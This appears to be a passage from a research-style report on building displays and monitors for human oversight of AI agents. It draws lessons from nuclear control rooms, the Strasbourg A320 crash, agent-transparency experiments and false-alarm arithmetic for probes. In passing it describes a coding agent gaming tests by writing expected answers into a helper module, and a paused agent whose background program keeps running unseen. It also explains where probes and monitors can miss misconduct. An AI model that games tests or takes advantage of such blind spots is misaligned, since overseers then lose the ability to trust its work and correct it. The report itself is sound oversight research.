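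Overall, people with the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. These outcomes are close to the ones that matter for overseeing an AI system. The researchers had introduced the faults themselves, so they could check diagnoses against the actual faults. In the 2026 chatbot study, by contrast, people could be counted as right just for agreeing with the display. Because the study ran for six months, novelty is also unlikely to explain the benefit. But individuals differed widely, so a good display doesn't ensure that a particular operator will do well.

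DURESS is also a very small plant, with ten controls. Its designers know every equation that governs it, and the people who ran it in experiments had not spent their careers using a different control panel. Experiments with licensed reactor operators are a harder test of an interface.

### Licensed operators at Halden

Lau, Jamieson and colleagues ran that test at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway (*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, 2008). Six crews from a working nuclear plant used a full simulator of the same kind of plant. The researchers had designed ecological displays only for the turbine side, which turns the reactor's steam into electricity, so the results concern the six people who ran it.

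Each of them used three displays. The traditional one was a computer version of the plant's original wall panels. The advanced one kept the same diagrams but added small trend graphs and some graphics that plant experts had chosen. The third was the ecological display. All three had the same alarms.

The crews went through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in three of them, and in the other three the operators had to work out their own response. The first alarm came five to ten minutes into each scenario, though an attentive operator might notice something earlier, and the scenario continued for 30 to 40 minutes after the alarm. An expert watched and gave points for actions that specialists had listed in advance as the best response. The researchers then adjusted the scores statistically for how demanding the operators had found the work.

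The ecological display helped in one of the four situations, the minutes before the first alarm in a scenario that no procedure covered. In the other three, the displays made little difference. The combined effect of display, scenario type and phase was statistically significant (p = .02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores, but the display alone had no significant effect (p = .41).

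This benefit is narrow, but it comes where an overseer would most want it. Designers can write alarms and procedures for faults they foresee, and operators who have these can manage with an ordinary display. Before the alarm, in a situation nobody planned for, operators have only the display and their understanding of the plant. A separate analysis found the same pattern in Halden's simulator for situation awareness, meaning the operators' grasp of what was happening and what would happen next. The ecological displays improved it only when operators could not rely on procedures.

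The theory had also predicted an advantage after the alarm, when operators had to solve the unfamiliar problem, but Lau and colleagues did not find one. Perhaps the alarms, which were identical for everyone, showed all the operators where to look. The operators also had about seven hours of training for the experiment, compared with whole careers using panels like the traditional ones. That difference may help explain why they found no advantage after the alarm, and it makes the benefit before the alarm more impressive.

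The evidence is still thin. Each operator faced only one unplanned event with the ecological display, because there were three displays and three scenarios of each type. The main result therefore comes from six periods of no more than ten minutes each. The expert who scored the operators watched them work and presumably knew which display they were using. As of 2008, the nuclear industry had not widely adopted the method. Vicente and Rasmussen mention one working reactor whose operators liked a display built on similar ideas, but the operators' approval is weak evidence that the display helped them.

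### When the sensors are poor

A display that shows relations between measurements needs more measurements than one that shows them singly, and they must be accurate. In the leaking tank, the discrepancy of 3 kg a second could just as well come from an outflow meter that reads 3 kg a second too low. The display makes the discrepancy obvious, but the operator still has to find out whether the tank or the meter is at fault.

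Missing sensors can remove the advantage that an ecological display has over a conventional piping diagram. Researchers compared the two displays with full plant instrumentation and with only the minimum. People diagnosed failures best with the ecological display and full instrumentation. With minimal instrumentation, performance fell under both displays, but it fell further under the ecological one, to slightly below the level of the conventional diagram. That last difference was not statistically significant.

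The tank suggests how this can happen. Suppose it has no outflow meter, so the software calculates the outflow from the mass balance. If 7 kg of water flows in each second and the volume falls by 1 litre a second, the software will report an outflow of 8 kg a second, and the funnel will match the water level. The display no longer shows the leak, because the software used the mass balance to fill in the missing number and can't also use it as a check. An operator would see a plausible picture of a tank meeting high demand, and might trust it more than a plain diagram with a gap where the meter should be.

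Random noise seems to do less harm. St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente (2013), in *Ecological interface design and sensor noise*, gradually increased the noise in some of the sensors of DURESS III. People with the ecological display reached their targets significantly faster than people without it at every level of noise. This is compatible with the missing-sensor experiment. Noisy readings vary above and below the true value, so a person can average them out by watching for a while, but watching doesn't reveal a flow that nobody measures. Reaching a target is also easier than diagnosing a failure.

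Even with perfect sensors, a display can show only the properties its designers chose. Vicente and Rasmussen accept that the operator has to trust the designer. In their shoe-tying example, the tension in the lace would reveal a break at once, but nobody thought to display it. They respond that a display built on the conservation of mass and energy remains useful even in faults the designers never imagined, because those laws hold in every fault.

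### What a neural network lacks

That defence is the hardest part to carry over to AI, because there is no agreed relation, comparable to conservation of mass, that holds while a language model behaves properly and visibly fails when it doesn't.

Exact relations are easy to find in a network. In most language models, for example, each layer adds its output to the list of numbers it received. Software could check this sum for every token, but the check couldn't distinguish a coding agent repairing the payment software from one writing the expected test answers into a helper module, because the sum would be correct in both cases, apart from rounding.

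The mass balance displayed for the tank failed because water was leaving by a route without a meter, although mass was still conserved. Engineers know the physical laws that govern a plant but have too few sensors, so a fault can show up as a mismatch between the measurements and those laws. Software with full access to a network can record every activation, which leaves no unmeasured flow to discover, but nobody knows which relations among the activations separate good conduct from bad.

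In terms of Rasmussen's hierarchy, researchers can state an AI system's purpose, such as giving honest help with a task, and list every part of its network, but they know much less about the levels between. They use features and circuits to describe the functions at those levels, but the descriptions are incomplete. Natural language autoencoders, for instance, reconstruct activations imperfectly even when the model is doing nothing wrong, so a reconstruction error can't serve as a warning the way 3 kg of missing water can.

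Without such relations, a dashboard of trait bars is much like the old control panels. It shows sycophancy and empathy separately, but not how the two should move together or which combinations of values would be impossible in a well-behaved model.

A weaker substitute would be to compare two sources that usually agree. When a model gives an answer, a truth probe should normally respond as it does to true statements, and a mismatch could prompt the overseer to look closer. But a mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as role-play, and the truth direction that Lampinen and colleagues studied could reverse partway through a conversation. Similarly, the pressuriser level at Three Mile Island was a good guide to the amount of coolant in normal operation, but during the accident it moved in the wrong direction.

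Experience in other fields is another reason not to simply copy control-room graphics. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* reviews 25 years in which the method spread from process control to other safety-critical work, and reports that many of these projects ran into usability problems and misconceptions about the method. *Ecological Interface Design (2019)*, a review of more than three decades of research, stresses that the support an interface gives must be grounded in the practical realities of a particular kind of work. A funnel graphic helps because water does accumulate in a tank, but a similar shape for a model's honesty would suggest a precision that the science doesn't yet have.

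An AI agent's work may offer better relations to check than its activations do. If the agent has repaired the payment software, the software should do about as well on new tests as on the ones the agent could see. Suppose it passes all 40 visible tests but only 9 of 40 new ones. That discrepancy points to cheating, or at least to a repair that doesn't work, just as the falling water level points to a leak. The engineer can find it without reading any activations. Such checks are possible only where someone can say what the finished work must satisfy, which rules out much open-ended research.

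## Why do trained operators misread the automation they supervise?

The light at Three Mile Island misled operators because it showed the command sent to a valve instead of the valve's position. Airline pilots have misread their automation even when the instruments were almost certainly working. An autopilot is also more like an AI agent than a reactor is, because it carries out long tasks by itself and changes what it is doing along the way.

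An automation surprise occurs when automation does something its operator did not expect and cannot immediately explain. Many of these surprises involve modes, which are states in which the system responds differently to the same input or event. An operator makes a mode error by doing what would be right in one mode while the system is in another. Typing a line of capital letters because caps lock is on is a mode error, and mode errors in aircraft can be fatal.

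### The descent into Strasbourg

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flown by the French airline Air Inter hit a mountain in darkness and cloud on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) reconstructs the flight's last minutes from the flight recorders.

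The autopilot could control a descent in two ways. In vertical speed mode, the pilot set a rate in feet per minute, and in flight path angle mode, a slope in degrees. Both modes used the same knob and small window. The window left out the last two zeros of a vertical speed, so "-33" meant 3,300 feet a minute, while "-3.3" meant a slope of 3.3 degrees. The button that switched between the modes was some distance from the knob.

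During his briefing, the captain correctly calculated that the approach needed a 3.3-degree slope, but the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical speed mode when he began the descent. He may have forgotten to change the mode, or pressed an identical button next to the knob that changed the units for altitude. He may also have meant to use vertical speed and dialled in the number from the briefing out of habit. The commission could not establish which happened, but it considered an equipment fault very improbable. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992* gives the rate for a 3.3-degree slope as 800 feet a minute, and the aircraft descended about four times as fast.

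It hit the mountain just under a minute after the descent began. Several displays could have revealed the error in that time.

| Display | What it showed | Why a pilot could miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Window on the autopilot panel | The selected number, with letters for the mode | The numerals were three times as large as the letters |
| Mode line on the main flight display | The active mode, with a box around it for ten seconds after a change | A pilot could read it only by looking almost straight at it |
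| Vertical speed indicator | A needle at the end of its scale, two digits, and an amber warning colour for about 40 seconds | The scale stopped at 2,000 feet a minute, so the pilot had to read and interpret the digits |
| Airspeed scale | Speed rising towards the limit for the wing flaps | The captain saw it but did not look for the cause |

The captain extended the airbrakes 28 seconds before impact to deal with the rising speed, treating a symptom of the steep descent as the whole problem. Twelve seconds later he said they would have to watch that the aircraft didn't descend, but by then it was about 500 feet too low. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway after a badly judged turn.

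The Commission of Investigation attributes the missed signals to how people filter information. People easily notice a signal that fits their picture of the situation, but one that contradicts it has to be much stronger to get their attention. The commission calls a display's ability to attract attention in such cases its "warning potential". Small letters have little warning potential because the pilot must look directly at them and then work out what they imply. A trait bar whose label changes from "honest" to "deceptive" would have the same weakness. The pulsing display that Karny and colleagues tested in 2026 should be harder to overlook, though their study did not measure whether people noticed it.

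The commission's *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* called for the panel to show targets in unambiguous units and for the main flight display to repeat them. The window now shows a descent of 3,300 feet a minute as "-3300", according to the FAA's *Airbus A320-111*.

The commission did not prove that the panel's design caused the crew's error. The pilots had skipped several required checks, and both were new to the aircraft. The captain had flown it for about 160 hours and the co-pilot for about 60. The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. The FAA notes that Air Inter had originally decided against these systems after trials produced many false alarms.

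### What experienced pilots did not know

In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. Those who replied had flown the aircraft for an average of 944 hours. About two-thirds agreed that its automation still surprised them at times, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the true proportions could be lower.

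The incidents they described show how a surprise develops. In one, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew did not change the cruising altitude in the flight computer, and the aircraft did not begin its descent at the planned point. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots. When the pilots started the descent themselves, the computer put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to the planned path. Another 28 reports involved mode changes that no pilot had commanded. For example, the autopilot can leave vertical speed mode on its own if the aircraft's speed strays too far from its target.

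Sarter and Woods then put 20 pilots through an hour-long flight in a training simulator. Fourteen had airline experience of the aircraft, averaging about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. Most handled routine tasks without difficulty, but unusual situations exposed gaps in their knowledge.

Before takeoff, the researchers asked pilots how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. Sixteen described pulling back the throttles and braking but did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttle, which would push the throttles forward again at that speed. Later in the flight, the simulator cut off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The pointer and guidance bars disappeared from the display, but some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at it.

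Designers of AI dashboards can take a warning from the missing pointer. If a probe stops working and its bar goes empty, the overseer may think the model is behaving well. The interface needs a separate, conspicuous sign that the reading has failed.

Some pilots were also unaware of gaps in their knowledge. One said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that routine flights let pilots rely on a few familiar methods and rarely expose the gaps. They also found that some pilots could recite how a function worked but could not apply that knowledge in flight.

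The pilots' answers to the takeoff questions may differ from what they would do with their hands on moving throttles. Some pilots argued that they could hold the throttles back, but Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not expect the throttles to move would be ready to do this.

### Looking without understanding

A pilot can miss a mode change by not looking at the display, or by looking and not understanding it. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000) describes an experiment that Boeing ran with NASA and the University of Illinois to investigate both possibilities. Ten captains and ten first officers, all working Boeing 747-400 pilots, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles while equipment recorded where they looked. At three points, the researchers artificially changed the mode display to see whether the pilot noticed. After the flight, they tested the pilots'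 knowledge of the automation.

The pilots looked at basic flight data far more than at the mode displays. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and they often missed changes the automation made by itself. In other cases they looked at the new mode but didn't work out how it would affect the aircraft. Gaps in their knowledge and the poor visibility of the system's state both contributed to these errors.

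A recording of someone's gaze is limited evidence of what they know. In *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, Mumaw and Billman point out that people may look at an indication without becoming aware of it or understanding it, and can be aware of information they did not look at directly. Similarly, a record of whether an overseer opened an alert is limited evidence of what the overseer knows.

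The coding agent's text and commands are a little like airspeed and altitude, because they show the supervising engineer directly what the system is doing. The "reward hacking" bar is more like the mode line, because it describes a state that may explain the behaviour. Pilots under pressure kept to the first kind of information. An overseer might do the same, and then a correct reading of the model's internals would not affect any decision. The apartment experiments suggested a different danger, in which extra numbers distracted people from an unusual case. The same panel could distract an overseer during a quiet hour and go unread during a busy one.

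### A formal test of a display

In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann published a formal method for checking whether a display gives an operator enough information for a task. It can detect some bad displays before anyone uses them.

The designer first lists the machine's states and the events that move it from one to another. The designer then describes the simplified picture of the machine that an operator would form from training and the display. To specify the task, the designer groups the states that require the same response from the operator. Software can then run the machine and the operator's picture side by side through every possible sequence of events. The display fails this check if the two can end up in states that require different responses.

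An invented coding agent with four states illustrates the method. The agent can be working or paused, and a program it started earlier may or may not be running in the background. The overseer wants to stop everything.

| State | Agent | Background program | Display | What the overseer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Working | None | "Working" | Press pause |
| 2 | Working | Running | "Working" | Press pause |
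| 3 | Paused | None | "Paused" | Nothing more |
| 4 | Paused | Running | "Paused" | Stop the program |

Suppose the overseer believes that pausing the agent stops everything. The system begins in state 1, as the overseer believes. The agent then starts a program, which moves the system to state 2. The display still reads "Working", but this does no harm yet because both states call for the same action. When the overseer presses pause, the system moves to state 4, where the program is still running. The overseer believes it is in state 3, where everything has stopped, so nobody stops the program.

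Designers can fix this by giving state 4 its own label, such as "Paused, program running". States 1 and 2 can still share a label, so the method also shows them what they can safely leave out. But the overseer may need to know in advance what pausing will do, perhaps because the program is halfway through transferring money. States 1 and 2 then need separate labels too, because the same button has different results in each.

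Passing this test is only a minimum requirement. The Strasbourg panel showed "-33" in one mode and "-3.3" in the other, with different letters beside them, so it would have passed a check that accepted any visible difference. The method assumes that operators notice the display and read it correctly, but in the eye-tracking experiment they often didn't.

A single bar for deception fails the test because it can look the same when the model is deceiving someone, which the overseer should stop, and when it is writing fiction, which needs no action. But designers can't apply the full method to a language model's internals, because nobody has a complete list of the model's states.

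### Taking over after watching

Even with a clear display, people find it hard to supervise a system that usually works. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, whose work the Strasbourg commission drew on, described the problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a job partly because they regard people as unreliable, but still rely on them for whatever cannot be automated, including taking over when the automation fails. The operator then faces the hardest part of the job with skills weakened by lack of practice, and may have to work out what has been happening before doing anything useful. While the automation is working, the operator has to watch for rare faults, which people find hard to do for long.

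Sarter and Woods similarly suggest that pilots who control an aircraft by instructing a computer can become less aware of the system, especially when the computer gives little feedback. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this loss of awareness in 1995 with a navigation task and a computer adviser. After the adviser failed, people took longer to decide, and the delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. They lost less awareness when they kept more control.

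A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that more automation generally improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed. This was most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as AI agents do.

Trust determines how often an operator checks. The Commission of Investigation observes that nobody can supervise a system in real time without assuming that it behaves as expected between checks. An operator who trusts the system too much checks too rarely, while one who trusts it too little has no attention left for anything else. The Strasbourg captain seems to have had both problems. He doubted his ability to handle the new aircraft, but he probably trusted the basic autopilot modes almost completely because they resembled those he knew from older aircraft.

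An engineer who has supervised coding agents for a year may be out of practice when an agent damages the payment software and someone has to repair it by hand, which is the problem Bainbridge described. A live display of the agent's internals could make the fault easier to notice, but it wouldn't give the engineer any practice at repairing it. If a bar on the display stays near zero for weeks, the engineer also has little reason to keep looking at it.

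Experience with a particular system also takes time to build. The commission cites research estimating that pilots need about 800 flying hours on a new-generation aircraft to form a clear idea of what they do and don't know about it. If the same figure applied to overseers, someone working 40 hours a week would need 20 weeks, and the developer might replace the model before then.

### Modes that nobody designed

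Language models have states somewhat like modes. For instance, the "opposite day" prompt that Lampinen and colleagues used reversed the model's truth direction. As with the pilots' flight computer, an event early in a session can affect what happens much later, when the operator may have forgotten it.

Engineers designed and named the autopilot's modes and wrote the rules for moving between them. The flight computer records exactly which mode is active, so the display only has to show it. Nobody designed the corresponding states of a language model, so researchers have to infer them from activations or behaviour and choose the labels themselves. An overseer can misread a correct display, as pilots do, but may also be reading a label that is wrong.

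The nearest parallel to an uncommanded mode change is persona drift, in which a model gradually moves away from the personality its developer gave it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) summarises the earlier evidence. Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when copies of a Llama model talked to each other. Lu and colleagues identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in activation space along which models drift in long conversations, particularly when the user is vulnerable or the topic is the model's own nature.

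An autopilot changes mode at a definite moment, and the A320 marks the change with a box. Drift may have no such moment, so the display's designer has to decide how much movement should trigger a warning. An overseer watching the drift may also get used to each small change. Showing the model's starting position beside its current one would make the total change easier to see, as long as the reading means the same thing throughout the conversation.

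Ko and Geiping also found regular patterns in where long conversations end up. They had language models debate 20 controversial topics, usually for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the replies started out similar to those of other models and then moved towards a style characteristic of that model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides. When two different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku drew other models strongly towards its own habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

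These results come from numerical summaries of the models' text, not their activations, and the changes were not necessarily misbehaviour. The results are evidence that some drift is predictable and visible without access to internals. The overseer of an agent that works with other agents may need to know which models the agent has exchanged messages with and how long it has been running.

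## Do operators supervise an automated agent better when it shows its reasoning?

The autopilots that surprised airline pilots displayed their mode, but not why they had entered it or what they would do next. The Boeing 737 crew might not have been surprised if a line of text had explained that the computer was putting the plane into a dive to get back to its planned path. Researchers, many of them working for the military, have tested whether explanations like this help people supervise automated agents. They use "transparency" to mean how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intentions, reasoning and plans.

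### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

The most widely used framework comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) builds on a standard account of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together and projects what will happen next. It lists what an agent should display to support each step. The example lines in the table are invented.

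| Level | What the agent displays | An agent that plans drone missions | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its state, its goal and the action it proposes | "Send drone 2 to search the north sector" | "Moving the refund logic into a helper module" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | "Drone 2 is the fastest one with enough fuel" | "Two refund tests fail because the logic exists in two places" |
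| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how sure it is | "Arrival in six minutes, but fog may slow it down" | "All 40 tests should pass, but currency conversion is untested" |

Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result, rather than all three levels, although nobody had tested this by 2017.

They also don't expect transparency to raise trust, since operators should trust an agent less when it shows poor reasons. The aim is for operators to accept the agent's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Of these outcomes, overriding wrong advice is the closest to catching misbehaviour.

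### Choosing plans for unmanned vehicles

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues tested the framework in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). College students directed unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air to defend a military base. For each mission, an agent offered two plans and recommended one, sometimes wrongly. The students also received four messages, such as patrol reports and vehicle updates, and two of these messages were relevant to the choice.

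The researchers compared three displays. The first showed only the plans. The second added text and a chart of how factors such as speed and coverage had influenced the recommendation. The third added projections and their uncertainty, with lines such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) gives the students' success rates with the second and third displays and the gain over the first. The top row of the table is derived from these figures.

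| Display | Accepted the recommendation when it was right | Rejected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% |
| Plans, reasons, projections and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The students got better at telling the agent's right recommendations from its wrong ones. They accepted 76% of the right recommendations with the plans alone and 89% with the full display, while their acceptance of wrong ones fell from 45% to 19%. Seeing the agent's reasons helped with both kinds of recommendation. The full display's extra information helped mainly with the wrong ones, since its two-point gain on right ones was not statistically significant.

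The full display did not slow the students down, and neither a questionnaire nor eye tracking detected any extra workload. The students also trusted the agent's decisions more with the full display than with the plans alone.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a revised interface that separated projections from uncertainty. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) reports that people again performed best when the interface showed everything, but they took significantly longer to respond. An overseer might not have that extra time. Participants also rated the display with uncertainty as the least usable, although Bhaskara could not tell from the early report of the study whether this difference, or the gain in performance, was statistically significant.

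### When more explanation brings errors back

Explanations do not always protect people from wrong advice. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy through a simulated city while watching for threats and answering messages from headquarters. An agent sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the report behind it, such as one hour.

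People who saw the agent's reason accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no reason. People who also saw the age of the report accepted about as many wrong recommendations as those who saw no reason, yet they trusted the agent more than those who saw the reason alone.

The age of a report matters because fog can lift within an hour. But the participants had to work out what the age implied while busy with other tasks, and the researchers suspect that its ambiguity caused the trouble. A fuller message may also have made the agent seem more thorough. A probe score or a percentage on an AI dashboard could be as ambiguous as the age of a report.

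In a second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the proposed one, so they could better judge the recommendation themselves, and the agent's reasons were less useful. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that the reasons seemed to harm people who described themselves as prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else. If this holds for AI systems, explanations may add little for an overseer who already understands the agent's commands, and may lead the overseer to check less carefully.

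Explaining a machine-learning model's predictions also failed to help in one experiment. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023) describes the experiment, in which 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing. A model gave them its prediction, with a chart of the inputs that had influenced it, the decision rules it had followed, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that these explanations improved the students' performance, their decisions about when to rely on the model, their trust or their workload. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

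### Nuclear operators and two kinds of automation

Choosing between two plans as a student is very different from supervising a system for hours as a professional. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) came much closer to professional supervision with three experiments on licensed nuclear plant operators, reported in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe the experiments in some detail in their wider review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

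The first two experiments studied automation of single components, such as the controllers for individual pieces of equipment. The transparent displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component, and operators could open separate displays to inspect the controllers and their programs. The second experiment also tested spoken messages about what the automation was doing.

Operators with this information responded faster to disturbances, noticed more process deviations, completed more of their tasks and found the work less complex. Their situation awareness did not improve in the first experiment, where the feedback covered only what had failed, but it did in the second, where the messages also explained why the equipment had failed. Operators rated their own awareness in both experiments, so these results may reflect their confidence more than what they knew.

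In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant from cold, and the operators had to watch it and step in if it was interrupted. Some operators had to infer what the agent was doing from the state of the plant, while others also had displays of its current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts. The extra displays made no difference to the operators' awareness, workload or success in meeting the plant's goals, but operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked less of the plant's information.

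Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that these operators struggled to watch the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. Someone watching a coding agent's commands beside a dashboard of its internals would face the same risk. This experiment is probably closer to overseeing a coding agent than the other transparency experiments described here, because trained people supervised an agent that carried out a long task by itself.

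But in the third experiment, the automation was more independent than in the others, and much of the information about it was on separate displays instead of beside the equipment. Either change could explain the poor result. The displays also seem to have mainly shown what the agent was doing and would do next, so the experiment was not a good test of whether explaining the agent's reasons helps operators. Skraaning and Jamieson cautiously conclude that designers should not assume that the benefits for single components will extend to agents.

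### What the reviews add up to

van de Merwe and colleagues searched two decades of research for experiments in safety-critical fields that compared more transparent automation with less transparent automation, and found 17. They grouped the results by what the operator had to do.

| Operator's task | Studies | Performance | Situation awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to an agent's proposals | 6 | Better choices, with mixed effects on speed | Too little evidence | No change |
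| Supervise an agent and step in | 5 | Mostly better, but worse with the plant-wide agent | Unchanged or better | Mostly lower or unchanged |
| Watch an agent | 6 | Rarely measured | Mixed | Mixed |

They conclude that transparency looks promising for the first two kinds of task and need not add to workload. The evidence is thinnest for passive monitoring, which people find hard and which makes up much of an AI overseer's work. In many of these studies, participants who only watched had no task the researchers could score.

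One of the better results for monitoring an agent comes from a study of a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues report that people understood the robot's reasons and predicted its next state better when the display showed its projections as well as its reasons. Adding the robot's uncertainty did not help further, although similar information had seemed to help the students who were choosing plans. The improvements were small, with the display accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores.

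The studies have other weaknesses. Twelve of the 17 used people without expertise in the job they were simulating, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Reporting was too uneven for van de Merwe and colleagues to combine the results statistically, so they based their conclusions on the direction of the findings.

Later studies partly address the lack of experts. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship navigators who had to interpret information from an automated system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on awareness and performance in this setting but none on workload. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025), greater transparency helped people decide more accurately when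 to use the automation, and improved their decision times and perceived workload.

Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* is less encouraging. Of 46 suitable experiments, 30 measured task performance, but they differed so much that only some could sensibly be compared. One analysis combined ten studies that tested the effect of disclosing one additional type of information. Rajabiyazdi reports that the result does not support the conclusion that transparency improves performance on average.

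The analysis undermines any general rule that showing operators more about an agent helps them supervise it better, but it doesn't establish that transparency has no effect. Transparency could help in some settings and harm in others, as the nuclear experiments suggest, and adding one type of information is a smaller change than going from a bare plan to a full explanation. Rajabiyazdi had also not yet assessed the quality of the studies or checked whether disappointing results had gone unpublished.

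Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, consider it "premature" to regard the three-level framework as validated, partly because researchers assigned the same kind of information to different levels in different studies. Two research teams could therefore both claim to test level 3 while showing people quite different information.

Neither camp is entirely independent. Chen helped design the framework and took part in several of the studies that support it, and Jamieson mentored Rajabiyazdi. There is fairly good evidence that explanations can help people judge a specific proposal, usually without adding to their workload. The evidence that explanations improve situation awareness is weaker, and the evidence that they help people who watch an agent that acts by itself is weaker still.

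### Accurate reasons and uncertain readings

Even the favourable results may not apply to a display of a neural network's internals. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, the agent's recommendations were sometimes wrong, but Bhaskara notes that the information supporting them was always accurate. Accurate reasons can help an operator spot a bad plan. For example, if the agent recommends a boat because it is the fastest, and the operator has just read that the boat's engine is damaged, the operator can see which assumption is wrong and reject the plan.

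Someone overseeing a language model can't count on reasons of this quality, because the model's written reasoning may be incomplete and inferences from its activations may be wrong. None of the experiments described above appears to have tested how operators cope when the displayed reasons are false.

The students' results allow a rough estimate of the danger. They rejected 55% of wrong recommendations with the plans alone and 81% with the full, accurate display. Suppose that a false and reassuring explanation would cut this to 20%, a figure invented for the example. If a fraction f of the explanations for wrong recommendations were false in this way, the overall percentage of wrong recommendations rejected would be

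81 × (1 − f) + 20 × f = 81 − 61f

This falls below 55 when f exceeds about 0.43. By this estimate, a display could be misleading in four out of ten of these cases and still be slightly better than no display.

However, f counts only cases where the agent is wrong. A probe could be right 99% of the time overall because the agent nearly always behaves well, yet miss most cases of an unfamiliar kind of misconduct. The display would then do harm in the cases it was meant to catch.

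Operators in the experiments could also check some of the agent's reasons against other information. An overseer can do the same with some readings of a model's internals. When the verbaliser's explanations indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 was treating an English-speaking user as a native Russian speaker, anyone could compare that with the conversation. A reading that the model suspects a test is much harder to check, and a bar labelled "deception" doesn't give the overseer a specific claim to check.

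An operator shown a model's internals also has to judge whether the display describes the model correctly. The framework's third level doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty. It covers cases such as a planning agent's uncertain estimate of whether fog will slow a drone, where the operator at least knows what the estimate is.

Experiments with more conventional decision aids suggest that information about reliability can help. Chen, Procci and colleagues describe a study by Rovira and colleagues in which colours marked each source of information behind an aid's advice as reliable, partly reliable or unreliable. When the work became demanding, performance fell less among people who saw these markings than among people who didn't. The designers could assign the colours because they knew what made each source unreliable, such as bad weather or old data. They may not know how reliable a probe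 is for a new kind of misconduct, and so may not know which colour to assign.

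## What happens when readings set off alarms, and who answers them?

An overseer needs to know how often a probe is wrong to judge how seriously to take its alarms. But even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than people can check, because agents take a great many steps and nearly all of them are harmless. The share of alarms that are true depends heavily on the base rate, or how often misconduct occurs among the steps the probe reads.

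### The arithmetic of rare misconduct

Suppose a company's coding agents take 1,000,000 steps in a day, and 100 of those steps are bad. A probe catches 95% of the bad steps and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900. It raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is true.

In general, let p be the base rate, s the share of bad steps the probe flags and f the share of good steps it flags. The share of alarms that are true is then

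(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Catching more of the bad steps hardly changes this figure. Raising s to 100% would add only five true alarms to about 10,000 alarms. Reducing f helps far more, but f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be true.

At five minutes each, the 10,094 alarms would take 841 hours to review, or one eight-hour shift for 105 people. The company might therefore add a second check, such as a language model that reads the text around each flagged step. If this check keeps 90% of the true alarms and 2% of the false ones, people would have far fewer alarms to review.

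| What raises the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are true | Reviewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Probe, then a second check | 86 | 200 | 30% | 24 hours |
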